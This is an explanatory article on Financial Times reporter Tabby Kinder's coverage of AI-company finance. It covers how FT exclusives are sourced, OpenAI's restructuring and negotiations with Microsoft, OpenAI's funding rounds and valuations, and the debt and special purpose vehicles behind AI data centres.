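# Tabby Kinder's Financial Times reporting on OpenAI, Anthropic and AI finance

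## Who is Tabby Kinder, and how does she report on AI companies?

Tabby Kinder is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. She covers the money behind the technology industry on the US West Coast, and much of her recent work concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Training and running these models takes compute, the computing power supplied by chips in data centres. OpenAI has spent more than its customers pay it, so it depends on investors, lenders, and suppliers willing to carry part of the cost. Kinder reports on who provides this money and on what terms. She doesn't write commentary, and her subject is the companies' finances rather than the risks of their technology.

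### From law firms to Silicon Valley

Kinder studied English literature at the University of Sussex and took a master's degree in journalism at Goldsmiths, University of London. She was a senior reporter and news editor at The Lawyer, a trade publication for the legal profession, before moving to Financial News, a Dow Jones title. Roush (2020), in *FT names Kinder its Asia financial correspondent*, says she covered hedge funds there, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and the wealthy. Graham (2019), in *FT hires Kinder for tax, accounting beat*, says she covered "alternative investments", a broader category that includes hedge funds. Kinder won the award for best newcomer to financial journalism at the State Street Institutional Press Awards in 2017.

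She then joined The Times as professional services correspondent. According to Graham, she broke news there about Britain's largest accountants, auditors and law firms, and about insolvency and restructuring, which is what happens when a company cannot pay its debts and its creditors have to divide what is left. The FT hired her to cover tax and accounting from July 2019 and made her Asia financial correspondent in September 2020. Before she wrote about any AI company, she had spent years covering audits, funds and failed businesses. That background suits AI finance fairly well, because much of the subject is about who owes what to whom, and who loses if a customer stops paying.

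Kinder came to AI through her post as West Coast financial editor, which the FT created for her. According to InPublishing's *Financial Times announces three appointments in the US*, she was to lead coverage of San Francisco as a financial centre, "including the transformation of venture capital firms into major financial players". Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Her remit ran from Big Tech to start-ups and put her "at the forefront of the burgeoning crypto sector in Silicon Valley". AI does not appear in the notice. The FT seems to have created the job because of crypto and the growth of venture firms into large financial institutions. AI then became the biggest thing that those firms and their larger rivals were funding.

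Kinder's appointment dates from about 2022. The FT announced it together with the return of Jennifer Hughes as US markets editor, which happened in 2022 according to the Milken Institute's biography of Hughes. In the same announcement, the FT said Eric Platt would cover a beat close to Kinder's from New York, including "shadow banking" (lending by institutions other than banks) and the growing role of private funds in corporate debt. Either of them could cover a story about a fund that lends money to build a data centre for an AI lab, which is one reason to expect a team to report such stories.

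The FT still called Kinder its "US west coast financial editor" in its podcast episode *What's the deal with OpenAI's deals?* (Manuela Saragosa, 2025), released on 19 November 2025. Her colleague Richard Waters has a similar title, "west coast editor", which the FT used to introduce him in its 2026 podcast *Space ecstasy*.

Her earlier stories from the West Coast covered venture investment outside the AI labs. In June 2023 she wrote about venture investors backing defence start-ups, which many of them had once avoided. In March 2024 she covered the fall in equity pay at start-ups. Young companies often pay staff partly in shares or in options to buy them, and because the shares don't trade on a stock exchange, their value depends on what investors last agreed to pay. In September 2024 she wrote about Hone Capital, a Chinese-owned investor in American start-ups, and the question of whose money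 was behind it. She returned to defence in a 2025 episode of the Financial Times podcast *Behind the Money*, explaining the rise in the shares of Palantir, a data analytics company that sells to the US government, and the doubts some investors had begun to raise about their price. The FT articles listed with that episode include one crediting the AI boom with lifting Palantir's quarterly revenue to $1bn.

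### How an FT exclusive comes about

OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies for most of the time Kinder has covered them. Private companies don't have to publish quarterly accounts or disclose important contracts, as companies listed on a US stock exchange must. A reporter therefore has to learn the terms of a funding round from someone who has seen the documents, such as an investor, banker, lawyer or employee. Most of these people have promised to keep quiet, and they talk on condition that the newspaper does not name them.

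The FT describes its unnamed sources in stock phrases, most often "people familiar with the matter". "People close to the talks" suggests participants or their advisers, and "insiders" suggests people within a company or its circle. The reporter knows who these people are. Readers can tell that there was more than one source and roughly how close they were to events, but usually not which side they were on. Before publishing, reporters also put their findings to the companies concerned, which may confirm, deny, correct or decline to comment. Declining to comment doesn't confirm or deny the story, though an outright denial would be some evidence against it.

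The other main ingredient is the paper's own arithmetic. An article of November 2025 on the borrowing behind OpenAI's data centres has both kinds of evidence side by side. It ran outside the FT as The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), and OODA Loop, a site that circulates news briefs, carried an extract. The $100bn appears to be a rounded sum of three amounts:

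| Amount | What it was | Basis the FT gave |
|---|---|---|
| At least $30bn | Borrowing by SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres | "FT analysis" |
| About $28bn | Loans that Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and similar companies rely on OpenAI deals to service | Two loans, with lenders and sites described |
| $38bn | A loan still under discussion with a group of banks | "People familiar with the matter" |

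These come to $96bn, and about two-fifths of the total was money that no bank had yet lent.

A reader can check the article's claims more fully in some rows than in others. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave are listed companies and publish their debts, so an outsider could repeat much of the first calculation, but might get a different answer depending on which of Oracle's loans they counted as borrowing for OpenAI. The $28bn matches two loans described in the same article, about $10bn from JPMorgan for a site in Texas and $18bn from a group of mostly Japanese banks for one in New Mexico. For the $38bn, the reader has only the FT's report and a forecast that the banks would finish in the coming weeks. The forecast makes the claim testable later, because a loan of that size is hard to hide.

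Reports about intentions are harder to test. In June 2025 the FT reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was ready to abandon talks with OpenAI over its restructuring. OODA Loop's *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* keeps the FT's attribution of this claim to "people with knowledge of its plans". OpenAI did restructure later that year, but that doesn't show whether Microsoft had seriously considered leaving, because a company can weigh an option and then not take it. A public report that one party will walk away from a negotiation may also strengthen that party's bargaining position, so a well-placed source can have a motive to talk even when the information is accurate. A careful reader would take the report as good evidence of what people near Microsoft were telling reporters that week, and as weaker evidence of what Microsoft would have done.

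The FT often relies on unnamed sources for facts and quotes a named outsider on what they mean. *OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft to unlock new funding and future IPO* (2025), an FT report carried by The Irish Times in May 2025, cited insiders for the claim that OpenAI would struggle to raise more cash if it failed to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also quoted Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, who said that a mission-driven company in need of investors' money is "in a dangerous position". Readers can look up Lund's work and judge her competence, but her comment doesn't corroborate the insiders' account, because she was interpreting OpenAI's position rather than confirming what happened in the talks.

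An FT exclusive can appear on dozens of sites within the hour, but this adds less support than it seems to, because nearly all of them are relaying the one article. When Reuters passed on another FT story about the same negotiations, in *Microsoft talks set to push OpenAI's restructure into next year* (2025), it added that it "has not verified this story and does not vouch for its accuracy". Corroboration comes when a second newsroom finds its own sources, a company confirms the news, or a filing or court document contains the same numbers.

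Kinder seldom works on these stories alone. Her frequent co-authors include Cristina Criddle, who reports on technology, and George Hammond, who covers venture capital and AI. Hammond, who joined her on the November 2025 podcast, also came to AI from finance and business reporting. He covered British housebuilders and then Asian finance for the FT, which made him West Coast deputy bureau chief in April 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief*. Readers can't tell from a shared byline who found which fact, and republished copies often drop the reporters' names and keep only a line of FT copyright. An FT article on OpenAI's finances from these years may well be partly Kinder's, but without a byline it should be credited to the paper.

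### The FT's own deal with OpenAI

The FT has a commercial tie to OpenAI, one of the companies Kinder covers. On 29 April 2024 the FT and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's answers would include attributed summaries and quotations of FT content, with links to it. They did not disclose the financial terms, according to a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral. The deal was OpenAI's first such agreement with a major UK news publisher, after similar ones with Axel Springer in Germany, Le Monde in France and Prisa in Spain. John Ridding, chief executive of the FT Group, said it was right for AI platforms to pay publishers for their material.

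The agreement gives the FT and its owner, the Japanese media company Nikkei, some financial interest in good relations with OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell how much while the price is secret. The licence covers the use of FT articles in ChatGPT. Bloomberg's account of it mentions no right for OpenAI to influence what the paper publishes and no special access for reporters to OpenAI's books. The deal doesn't imply that an FT story about OpenAI must be friendly or must come from the company.

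The coverage since then shows little sign of softness. The FT has called OpenAI heavily loss-making, questioned how it could fund $1.4tn of deals, and reported on the debts its partners were taking on for its benefit. This is only partial reassurance, because readers cannot see the stories a newspaper decided not to pursue. Other newspapers have interests too. The New York Times sued OpenAI for breach of copyright in December 2023 and still covers the company, despite having a commercial stake in opposing it.

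### Valuation, annualised revenue and cash burn

Reports on the AI labs often cite three figures that are easy to mistake for something larger or more certain than they are. One imaginary start-up can illustrate all three.

A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for a share of it. If investors pay $1bn for new shares that amount to 5 per cent of a start-up, its valuation is $20bn, even though nobody has offered to buy the other 95 per cent at that price. The new investors may also have better rights than other shareholders, such as getting their money back first in a sale, which makes an ordinary share worth less than the valuation implies. The FT described OpenAI as a $300bn company in an article on Microsoft in June 2025. By the spring of 2026 the figure was $852bn, and some of OpenAI's backers had begun to doubt it, according to the Financial Times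 podcast *OpenAI investors question its valuation*.

Annualised revenue, which companies also call run-rate revenue, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Suppose the start-up sells $50m of services in January and $5m more in each following month, reaching $105m in December. Multiplying December's figure by 12 gives annualised revenue of $1.26bn, while actual sales for the year were $930m. Both numbers are correct, but they give different impressions of how expensive the company is. A valuation of $20bn is about 16 times annualised revenue and more than 21 times actual sales. Annualising a month's revenue means assuming that later months will match it. That may understate future sales if the company is growing fast, or overstate them if its customers pay by use and can leave at any time.

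Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. If the start-up collects its $930m from customers and spends $1.5bn in the same year, it burns $570m, and the $1bn it raised from investors would last about 21 months at that rate. Burn differs from the loss in a company's accounts because paying staff in shares adds to the loss without using cash, while buying chips uses cash at once even though accountants spread the cost over several years. Burn also depends on who owns the equipment. A lab that buys its own chips burns the full price on delivery. If another company borrows to buy the chips and rents them to the lab, the lab burns only the rent as it falls due, and the other company owes the debt.

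## What did she report about OpenAI's fundraising, restructuring and talks with Microsoft?

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Elon Musk and nine others. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, so that outsiders could invest in exchange for a share of future profits, up to a cap. With a cap of ten times, for example, an investor who put in $1bn could receive at most $10bn. Profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told early backers to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that its mission came before their returns, according to an FT report that The Irish Times carried in May 2025. Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019 and had put in more than $13bn by 2025.

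Microsoft also had a commercial contract with OpenAI, which ran to 2030 and mattered at least as much as its investment. The contract gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property, exclusive rights to sell access to the models, and 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenues up to $92bn.

The nonprofit's directors used their control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. The FT reported that investors were trying to replace the directors and bring him back, with the support of Microsoft and Thrive Capital, OpenAI's two largest investors. Altman returned, but his backers had learned that a board whose first duty was to the mission could remove him without asking them. City AM's *OpenAI investors looking to oust board and reappoint Altman as chief*, which relayed the story, doesn't name any FT reporter, and nothing else connects Kinder with the FT's coverage of the crisis.

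### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

By late 2024 OpenAI was raising sums that few people would give as a donation. It raised $6.6bn in October 2024 and announced a round of up to $40bn the following March. One person close to the company told the FT that raising "$40 billion under a capped profit structure is not achievable". Altman made a similar point at a New York Times conference in December 2024, saying that OpenAI would have chosen a different structure if it had known how much capital it would need.

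Under their contracts, investors in both rounds would see their equity turn into debt and could claim some of their money back if OpenAI failed to become a more conventional for-profit company. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the $40bn round, could cut its $30bn investment by $10bn if OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025. People close to OpenAI were confident that investors would stay even if the change came late.

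Only OpenAI's insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the new structure, according to The Edge Singapore, and Microsoft was the only investor OpenAI was negotiating with. This put Microsoft in a strong position, because billions of dollars depended on OpenAI meeting a deadline, while Microsoft already had a workable contract for another five years.

### The report that Microsoft might walk away

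On 18 June 2025, Kinder, Cristina Criddle, Rafe Uddin and George Hammond reported in the FT that Microsoft had considered halting its talks with OpenAI if the two companies could not agree on critical issues, above all the size of Microsoft's future stake. Reuters relayed the claim within hours in *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

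According to PYMNTS's summary of the FT story, *Tensions Rise as Microsoft Considers Ending OpenAI Negotiations* (2025), the stakes under discussion had ranged from 20 to 49 per cent. At OpenAI's $300bn valuation, the difference was worth $87bn. If the talks failed, Microsoft would rely on its existing contract until 2030, unless OpenAI offered terms at least as good.

A person close to Microsoft called the status quo acceptable. Another person, who had discussed the talks with Microsoft executives, said this was because investors cared about Microsoft's revenue, not its stake in OpenAI, and the proposed deal moved revenue away from Microsoft. Keeping the status quo was a fairly believable fallback, since Microsoft could go on selling OpenAI's models and collecting its share of revenue without owning any ordinary shares. But it would also have had something to lose, because its access would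 have ended in 2030 and OpenAI, if short of money, might have produced worse models before then.

People on OpenAI's side thought Microsoft was bluffing, or at least bargaining. One said Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat" and needed OpenAI's technology to compete with Google and Meta. A person close to Microsoft replied that OpenAI was no longer necessarily ahead of other AI developers. In May, Microsoft had begun offering its cloud customers Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI. Two former Microsoft executives attributed part of the bad feeling to Altman's demands for more computing power sooner. The Wall Street Journal had reported the same week that OpenAI was considering accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

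In a joint statement, the companies praised their "long-term, productive partnership" and said they were optimistic about continuing to build together. The unnamed sources who said Microsoft was ready to leave also stressed that it was acting in good faith, and that the two sides met daily and hoped for a deal. The FT's headline, which had Microsoft "prepared to walk away", gave a stronger impression than the article as a whole.

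### Access beyond 2030 and the clause on artificial general intelligence

Five weeks earlier the FT had reported that Microsoft was offering to give up some of its equity in exchange for technology that OpenAI develops after 2030, citing three people with direct knowledge of the talks. Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to TechCentral. The Irish Times' copy of the FT report names no authors, but it fits the June story well, since in both Microsoft cares more about access and revenue than about the size of its shareholding.

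The two companies were also negotiating over a clause that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's contract. OpenAI defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built such a system, Microsoft would have no right to it, despite funding OpenAI. OpenAI included the clause to keep a potentially very powerful technology under the nonprofit's control and prevent its commercial misuse.

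In December 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI was discussing removing the "AGI" clause from its agreement with Microsoft to attract more investment. OpenAI's board had not made a decision, and the company declined to discuss the specifics. Today in the Markets' repost of the article, *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft*, names only Madhumita Murgia, for additional reporting, so it gives no reason to credit Kinder.

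The definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was too vague for a deal worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100bn in total. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted the clause removed entirely in 2025, while OpenAI wanted to keep at least a weaker version as leverage.

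### What the companies agreed

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, which Fortune (2025) called "light on details". They announced the full agreement on 28 October, and OpenAI completed its restructuring the same day. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

Microsoft received roughly 27 per cent of the new company, worth about $135bn, according to the joint statement that Sherwood News quoted. Those figures imply that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500bn and that Microsoft's stake was worth about ten times what it had invested. Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that reach AGI, as PYMNTS reported from Reuters. The agreement kept a weaker version of the AGI clause. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached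 AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, and less depended on the result. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first.

Fortune (2025) said Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* pointed out that the agreement gave OpenAI what it most needed by removing the constraints on its fundraising.

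The companies revised the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it became non-exclusive. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read those last words, it seems correctly, as the end of the AGI clause, since nothing in the announced payments or licence now depended on whether OpenAI reached AGI.

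The FT's reports from 2024 and 2025 can now be set against these announcements:

| What the FT reported | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was discussing the removal of the AGI clause (December 2024) | The clause survived in October 2025 in a weaker form and ended in April 2026 | Came true, 16 months later |
| Microsoft was offering equity for access beyond 2030 (May 2025) | Microsoft's access now runs to 2032 | Access came true; the trade is impossible to check |
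| Proposals for Microsoft's stake ranged from 20 to 49 per cent (June 2025) | Microsoft received about 27 per cent | Consistent, but the range was very wide |
| Microsoft was reluctant to give ground on access or revenue (June 2025) | It kept both in 2025, then gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap in 2026 | True of the first deal, less so of the second |
| Microsoft would fall back on its contract to 2030 if talks failed (June 2025) | The talks succeeded | Impossible to check |
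| The talks would push the restructuring into 2026 (another FT report of 2025) | OpenAI finished in October 2025 | Wrong |

Whether Microsoft traded equity for access is hard to check because nobody outside the talks knows what stake it would have received otherwise. The companies said that Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 per cent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, so the fall to 27 per cent reflects new investment and is not evidence of a concession. The Decoder had reported that, later in the talks, Microsoft was expected to receive 30 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the 32.5 per cent figure.

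The June report put Microsoft's existing revenue share at 20 per cent, up to $92bn. The April 2026 announcement confirmed that there was a percentage and that a cap would apply, but gave neither figure. Its wording suggests that the cap was new, although the June report had already described one. Either the companies replaced an old limit with a lower one, or the earlier figure described something slightly different.

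### Did the nonprofit keep control?

Under OpenAI's late-2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had a stake in the business and access to its technology, but not ultimate control. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control and promised it a substantial shareholding and the power to nominate the company's directors. In September OpenAI valued that stake at $100bn and said it would make the nonprofit one of the "most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Financial Details of Restructuring Plan, New Deal With Microsoft* (2025) reported. Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, had argued since 2024 that any restructuring would give the nonprofit full value for what it owned and more means to pursue its mission.

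Critics thought the promise of control did not address the main problem. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer in the suit against OpenAI, said the charity was still handing its assets and technology to private persons, including Altman, for private gain. Altman received no shares in the October restructuring, although the FT had reported in 2024 that he might. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, said the plan would let wealth and power from AGI "be reallocated from the public to OpenAI's investors".

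OpenAI has the stronger argument about who appoints the directors. Muppidi and Holmes, in *What the OpenAI Restructuring Means*, also concluded that a nonprofit board would still effectively control the company. The nonprofit's control comes from its rights over the board, not the size of its holding. Sherwood News described the nonprofit as worth $130bn at the time of the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's stake.

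Hedley's objection about money is harder to answer. The restructuring turned capped claims on profit into ordinary shares with uncapped returns. If OpenAI does only moderately well, the nonprofit is probably better off, because it owns around a quarter of the company and no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined, which is the case the caps were meant for, the nonprofit will probably receive much less than it would have under the old arrangement, and the investors much more.

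When the AGI clause ended, the nonprofit's board also gave up its power to withhold OpenAI's most advanced systems from Microsoft, the company's largest commercial partner, by declaring that they were AGI. Microsoft now has a licence through 2032 whatever the board declares. The board still has a good deal of influence over what the company builds and releases because it appoints the company's directors.

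### The funding rounds and what they valued

The FT reported on most of OpenAI's large funding rounds from 2024 on, but Kinder's name does not appear in any of the republished copies or summaries. OpenAI restructured mainly to make these rounds possible.

| Date | New money | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | Thrive Capital (lead), SoftBank, Microsoft, Altimeter |
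| March 2025 | Up to $40bn | $300bn | SoftBank (lead); Dragoneer led an $8.3bn portion in August |
| October 2025 | None; employees sold existing shares | $500bn | Buyers of employees' shares |
| February to April 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon ($50bn), Nvidia ($30bn), SoftBank ($30bn) |
| November 2026 | $15bn by 12 November | $1.25tn | Emirati investors, Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, according to the FT's report before the close |

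The FT's stories use both "post-money" valuations, which include the cash investors are putting in, and "pre-money" valuations, which leave it out. Lu, at Sherwood News, gave the post-money figure of $157bn for October 2024, while the FT's article that December used $150bn, which is about the same valuation without the new $6.6bn. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, also used a post-money figure. The FT called OpenAI a $260bn start-up in May 2025 and a $300bn one in June, although its valuation had not risen in between.

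A round's headline sum can also be much larger than the initial payment. In March 2025 OpenAI immediately received only $10bn of the planned $40bn, three-quarters of it from SoftBank, according to Fortune (2025). The next large round had more conditions. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110bn of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730bn. The FT's report, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026), said the round "could raise as much as" that amount. Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay in three instalments. Amazon would pay $15bn at first and its other $35bn only when OpenAI went public or built AGI, which would once have cut Microsoft off.

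That report proved fairly accurate. It forecast a further $10bn or so from sovereign wealth funds and investment firms. The completed round raised $122bn, which added to the $730bn gives the $852bn valuation. Microsoft had not joined the February deal, but CFOtech UK's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) listed it among the participants by April. The FT's sources also expected a stock market listing as early as the end of 2026, but by October OpenAI was planning one for 2027.

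OpenAI then sought $30bn at a valuation of $1.4tn, but cut the valuation to $1.25tn and later cut the target to about $20bn as AI stocks fell and some investors reduced their commitments. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relayed the lower target from an FT report of 30 October, which also said that the first close would probably bring in less than $20bn. It did bring in less, although reports of the amount differed. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put it at $11bn a week later, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a figure of $15bn from CNBC on 12 November.

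The new valuation was still about 47 per cent higher than the one in the spring, though it was based on the sale of only about 1.2 per cent of the company. The FT expected investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, to be the largest backers. Their deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region.

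## Who borrows to build the AI labs' data centres?

Even funding rounds of this size don't cover all the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use. Other companies borrow to build many of the data centres, and the labs pay to use them. Kinder was reporting on this borrowing by November 2024, when it was still a niche business.

### Loans secured on chips

That month she reported that Blackstone, Pimco, Carlyle, BlackRock and other Wall Street institutions had lent more than $11bn to neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and data centre capacity. CoreWeave, which started out mining cryptocurrency in 2017, dominated the market, having raised more than $10bn of debt in 12 months. Lambda Labs had borrowed $500m from Macquarie. Moomoo's *Wall Street Frenzy Creates $11bn Debt Market for AI Groups* reproduces her article.

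CoreWeave raised its first big loan, $2.3bn, in August 2023. It had won a contract to supply computing power to Microsoft, and it took the contract to lenders to borrow money for the Nvidia chips (GPUs) it needed. The lenders took the chips and the customer contracts as security, and CoreWeave could use its customers' payments to cover the interest and repay the debt. Its annual revenue at the time was just $25m, so the lenders were relying on Microsoft much more than on CoreWeave's own record. People with knowledge of the contract said it would bring in more than $1bn over several years. If it brought in only a little more than that, it could not have repaid the loan by itself, and the lenders would also have needed CoreWeave to find other customers.

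Suppose a neocloud buys $1bn of chips with $300m of its own money and $700m of debt. Two years later it has repaid $250m and owes $450m, but newer models have halved the value of its chips to $500m. The lender loses nothing while the customer keeps paying, but the chips are worth only $50m more than the debt. If the customer leaves, the neocloud has to find another at the current market rent. If that rent is too low and the neocloud defaults, the lender takes the chips and any remaining contracts. Selling the chips for $300m would leave the lender $150m short, unless it could also claim the neocloud's other assets. Customers are most likely to leave when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used chips sell for the least.

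When Kinder wrote, an hour of GPU time rented for about $2 in some markets, down from $8 earlier in 2024. Nate Koppikar of the hedge fund Orso Partners, a short seller who bets on prices falling, told the FT that chips are "a depreciating, not appreciating, asset". A banker on the debt deals took comfort from Nvidia's control of the supply chain, because Nvidia "won't let things get too bad". Nvidia had a motive to help, since it had invested in neoclouds that were also among its largest customers, but that motive protected lenders much less than a guarantee would.

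CoreWeave was still borrowing this way in 2026. In August it closed a $2.6bn loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. During roughly the last two years of the loan, repayment depends on CoreWeave finding customers for ageing chips. The lenders protected themselves by financing only 70 per cent of the chips' cost and taking a guarantee from CoreWeave, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. On an $8.5bn loan backed by a contract with Meta, they mostly did without CoreWeave's guarantee.

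### Who loses what at Abilene

In August 2025 Kinder examined who was paying for the buildings and power that the chips need, in the Financial Times article *Who pays for the $3tn AI building boom?* (2025). Morgan Stanley expected the world to spend almost $3tn on data centres by 2029, with only $1.4tn coming from the big technology companies' own budgets. *What I read yesterday*, by sanj2f3 (2025), reproduced much of the article, including its account of "build-to-suit" projects, in which a developer builds a data centre for a tenant that has already signed a long lease. Lenders to these projects rely on the tenant's ability to pay the rent.

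For OpenAI's first large American site, in Abilene, Texas, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the neocloud Crusoe set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt. The SPV raised about $5bn from investors, roughly $3bn of it from Blue Owl, and borrowed about $10bn from JPMorgan. Oracle leased the site for 17 years, according to the FT's November 2025 report in The Irish Times, or for 15 years, according to Kinder's articles that August and December. Oracle sells the computing power to OpenAI and pays rent to the SPV, which repays JPMorgan and keeps what is left for its owners. Blue Owl was aiming for a return of up to 25 per cent.

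JPMorgan's loan is non-recourse, meaning that the bank can claim the project's assets but not its owners' other assets. If Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan would take the land and the data centre. Suppose the SPV still owed the full $10bn at that point. If the site sold for $12bn, the bank would get all its money back and the owners would recover $2bn of their $5bn. If it sold for $8bn, the owners would lose everything and the bank would lose $2bn, less anything the SPV recovered from Oracle for breaking the lease. JPMorgan could not pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for the difference. OpenAI would lose the use of the site but would owe the bank nothing.

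If OpenAI stopped paying instead, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle's $300bn agreement to supply OpenAI covers about five years, while the lease runs for at least 15, so Oracle also bears the risk that OpenAI leaves when the agreement ends. One banker told Kinder that in five years no landlord would get "a lease renewal at anywhere near the rates you have now". At Abilene, a fall in rates like that would hurt Oracle before the landlord, because Oracle would still pay the old rent while reselling the capacity at the lower price.

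The $15bn probably doesn't cover the chips. Rob Horn of Blackstone told Kinder that a one-gigawatt data centre costs over $10bn and its equipment another $30bn or more, and Abilene is about twice that size.

### The $96bn tied to OpenAI

The Abilene loan was part of the roughly $96bn of debt tied to OpenAI that the FT counted in November 2025. That total included $38bn that banks were still discussing for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, which the developer Vantage was building for Oracle. The copy of the article in The Irish Times has no reporters' names on it.

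OpenAI itself had little debt and had not drawn on its $4bn credit line from banks. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as a question: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" OpenAI told the FT that a shortage of compute was the biggest constraint on its growth. The shortage explains why OpenAI wants the data centres, but not who should bear the loss if its customers turn out to need fewer of them.

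The FT acknowledged that the true figure might be much higher. SoftBank had raised about $20bn that year for AI investments, mostly for OpenAI, and CoreWeave had borrowed more than $10bn to lease space for its Microsoft contracts, some of which might end up serving OpenAI. But a person close to SoftBank said that the group had repaid $1bn of an $8.5bn loan for its OpenAI investment and had used several billion dollars of the new money to redeem old bonds. The $96bn is best read as a rough minimum for the debt that depended on OpenAI, provided that the last $38bn went ahead.

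Lenders can buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults and cost more when default seems more likely. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, cited Deutsche Bank figures showing that the price of five years' protection on Oracle's debt had risen from about 0.44 to 1.04 per cent a year since late September. Protection on CoreWeave's debt cost around 6.4 per cent.

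### Do SPVs spread the risk or hide it?

Kinder reported in December 2025 that technology companies had moved more than $120bn of data centre spending off their balance sheets through special purpose vehicles (SPVs). Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025) closely paraphrased her analysis. Meta, xAI, Oracle and CoreWeave led this shift. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had disclosed no significant SPV deals.

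The largest example was Hyperion, Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana. An SPV called Beignet Investor raised about $27bn in loans from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others, and $3bn of equity from Blue Owl. None of the debt went on Meta's balance sheet, which made it easier for Meta to sell another $30bn of bonds a few weeks later. But Meta gave the investors a "residual value guarantee", which means it has to compensate them if it doesn't renew the lease and the data centre is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta therefore kept much of the risk that the site becomes obsolete, and would probably have to pay at a time when its other AI investments were also doing badly.

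These arrangements have a sensible rationale. Insurers and credit funds want steady income over many years, and a data centre with a reliable tenant can provide it. The tenant avoids paying the whole cost upfront, and a failed project doesn't bankrupt its owner. Matthew Mish, a credit strategist at UBS, said most investors thought it "a good thing you ultimately end up with hyperscaler risk". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and most have strong finances.

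Many of the loans depend on the same few tenants, however. Kinder noted that lenders to several data centres could all suffer if one tenant faltered. Much of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets, and outsiders can see little of what those funds hold. Some bankers had also begun pooling AI loans and selling slices to other investors, though two of them put these deals at less than $10bn in total. Mish himself thought that SPVs left the hyperscalers' credit quality worse than analysts' models implied.

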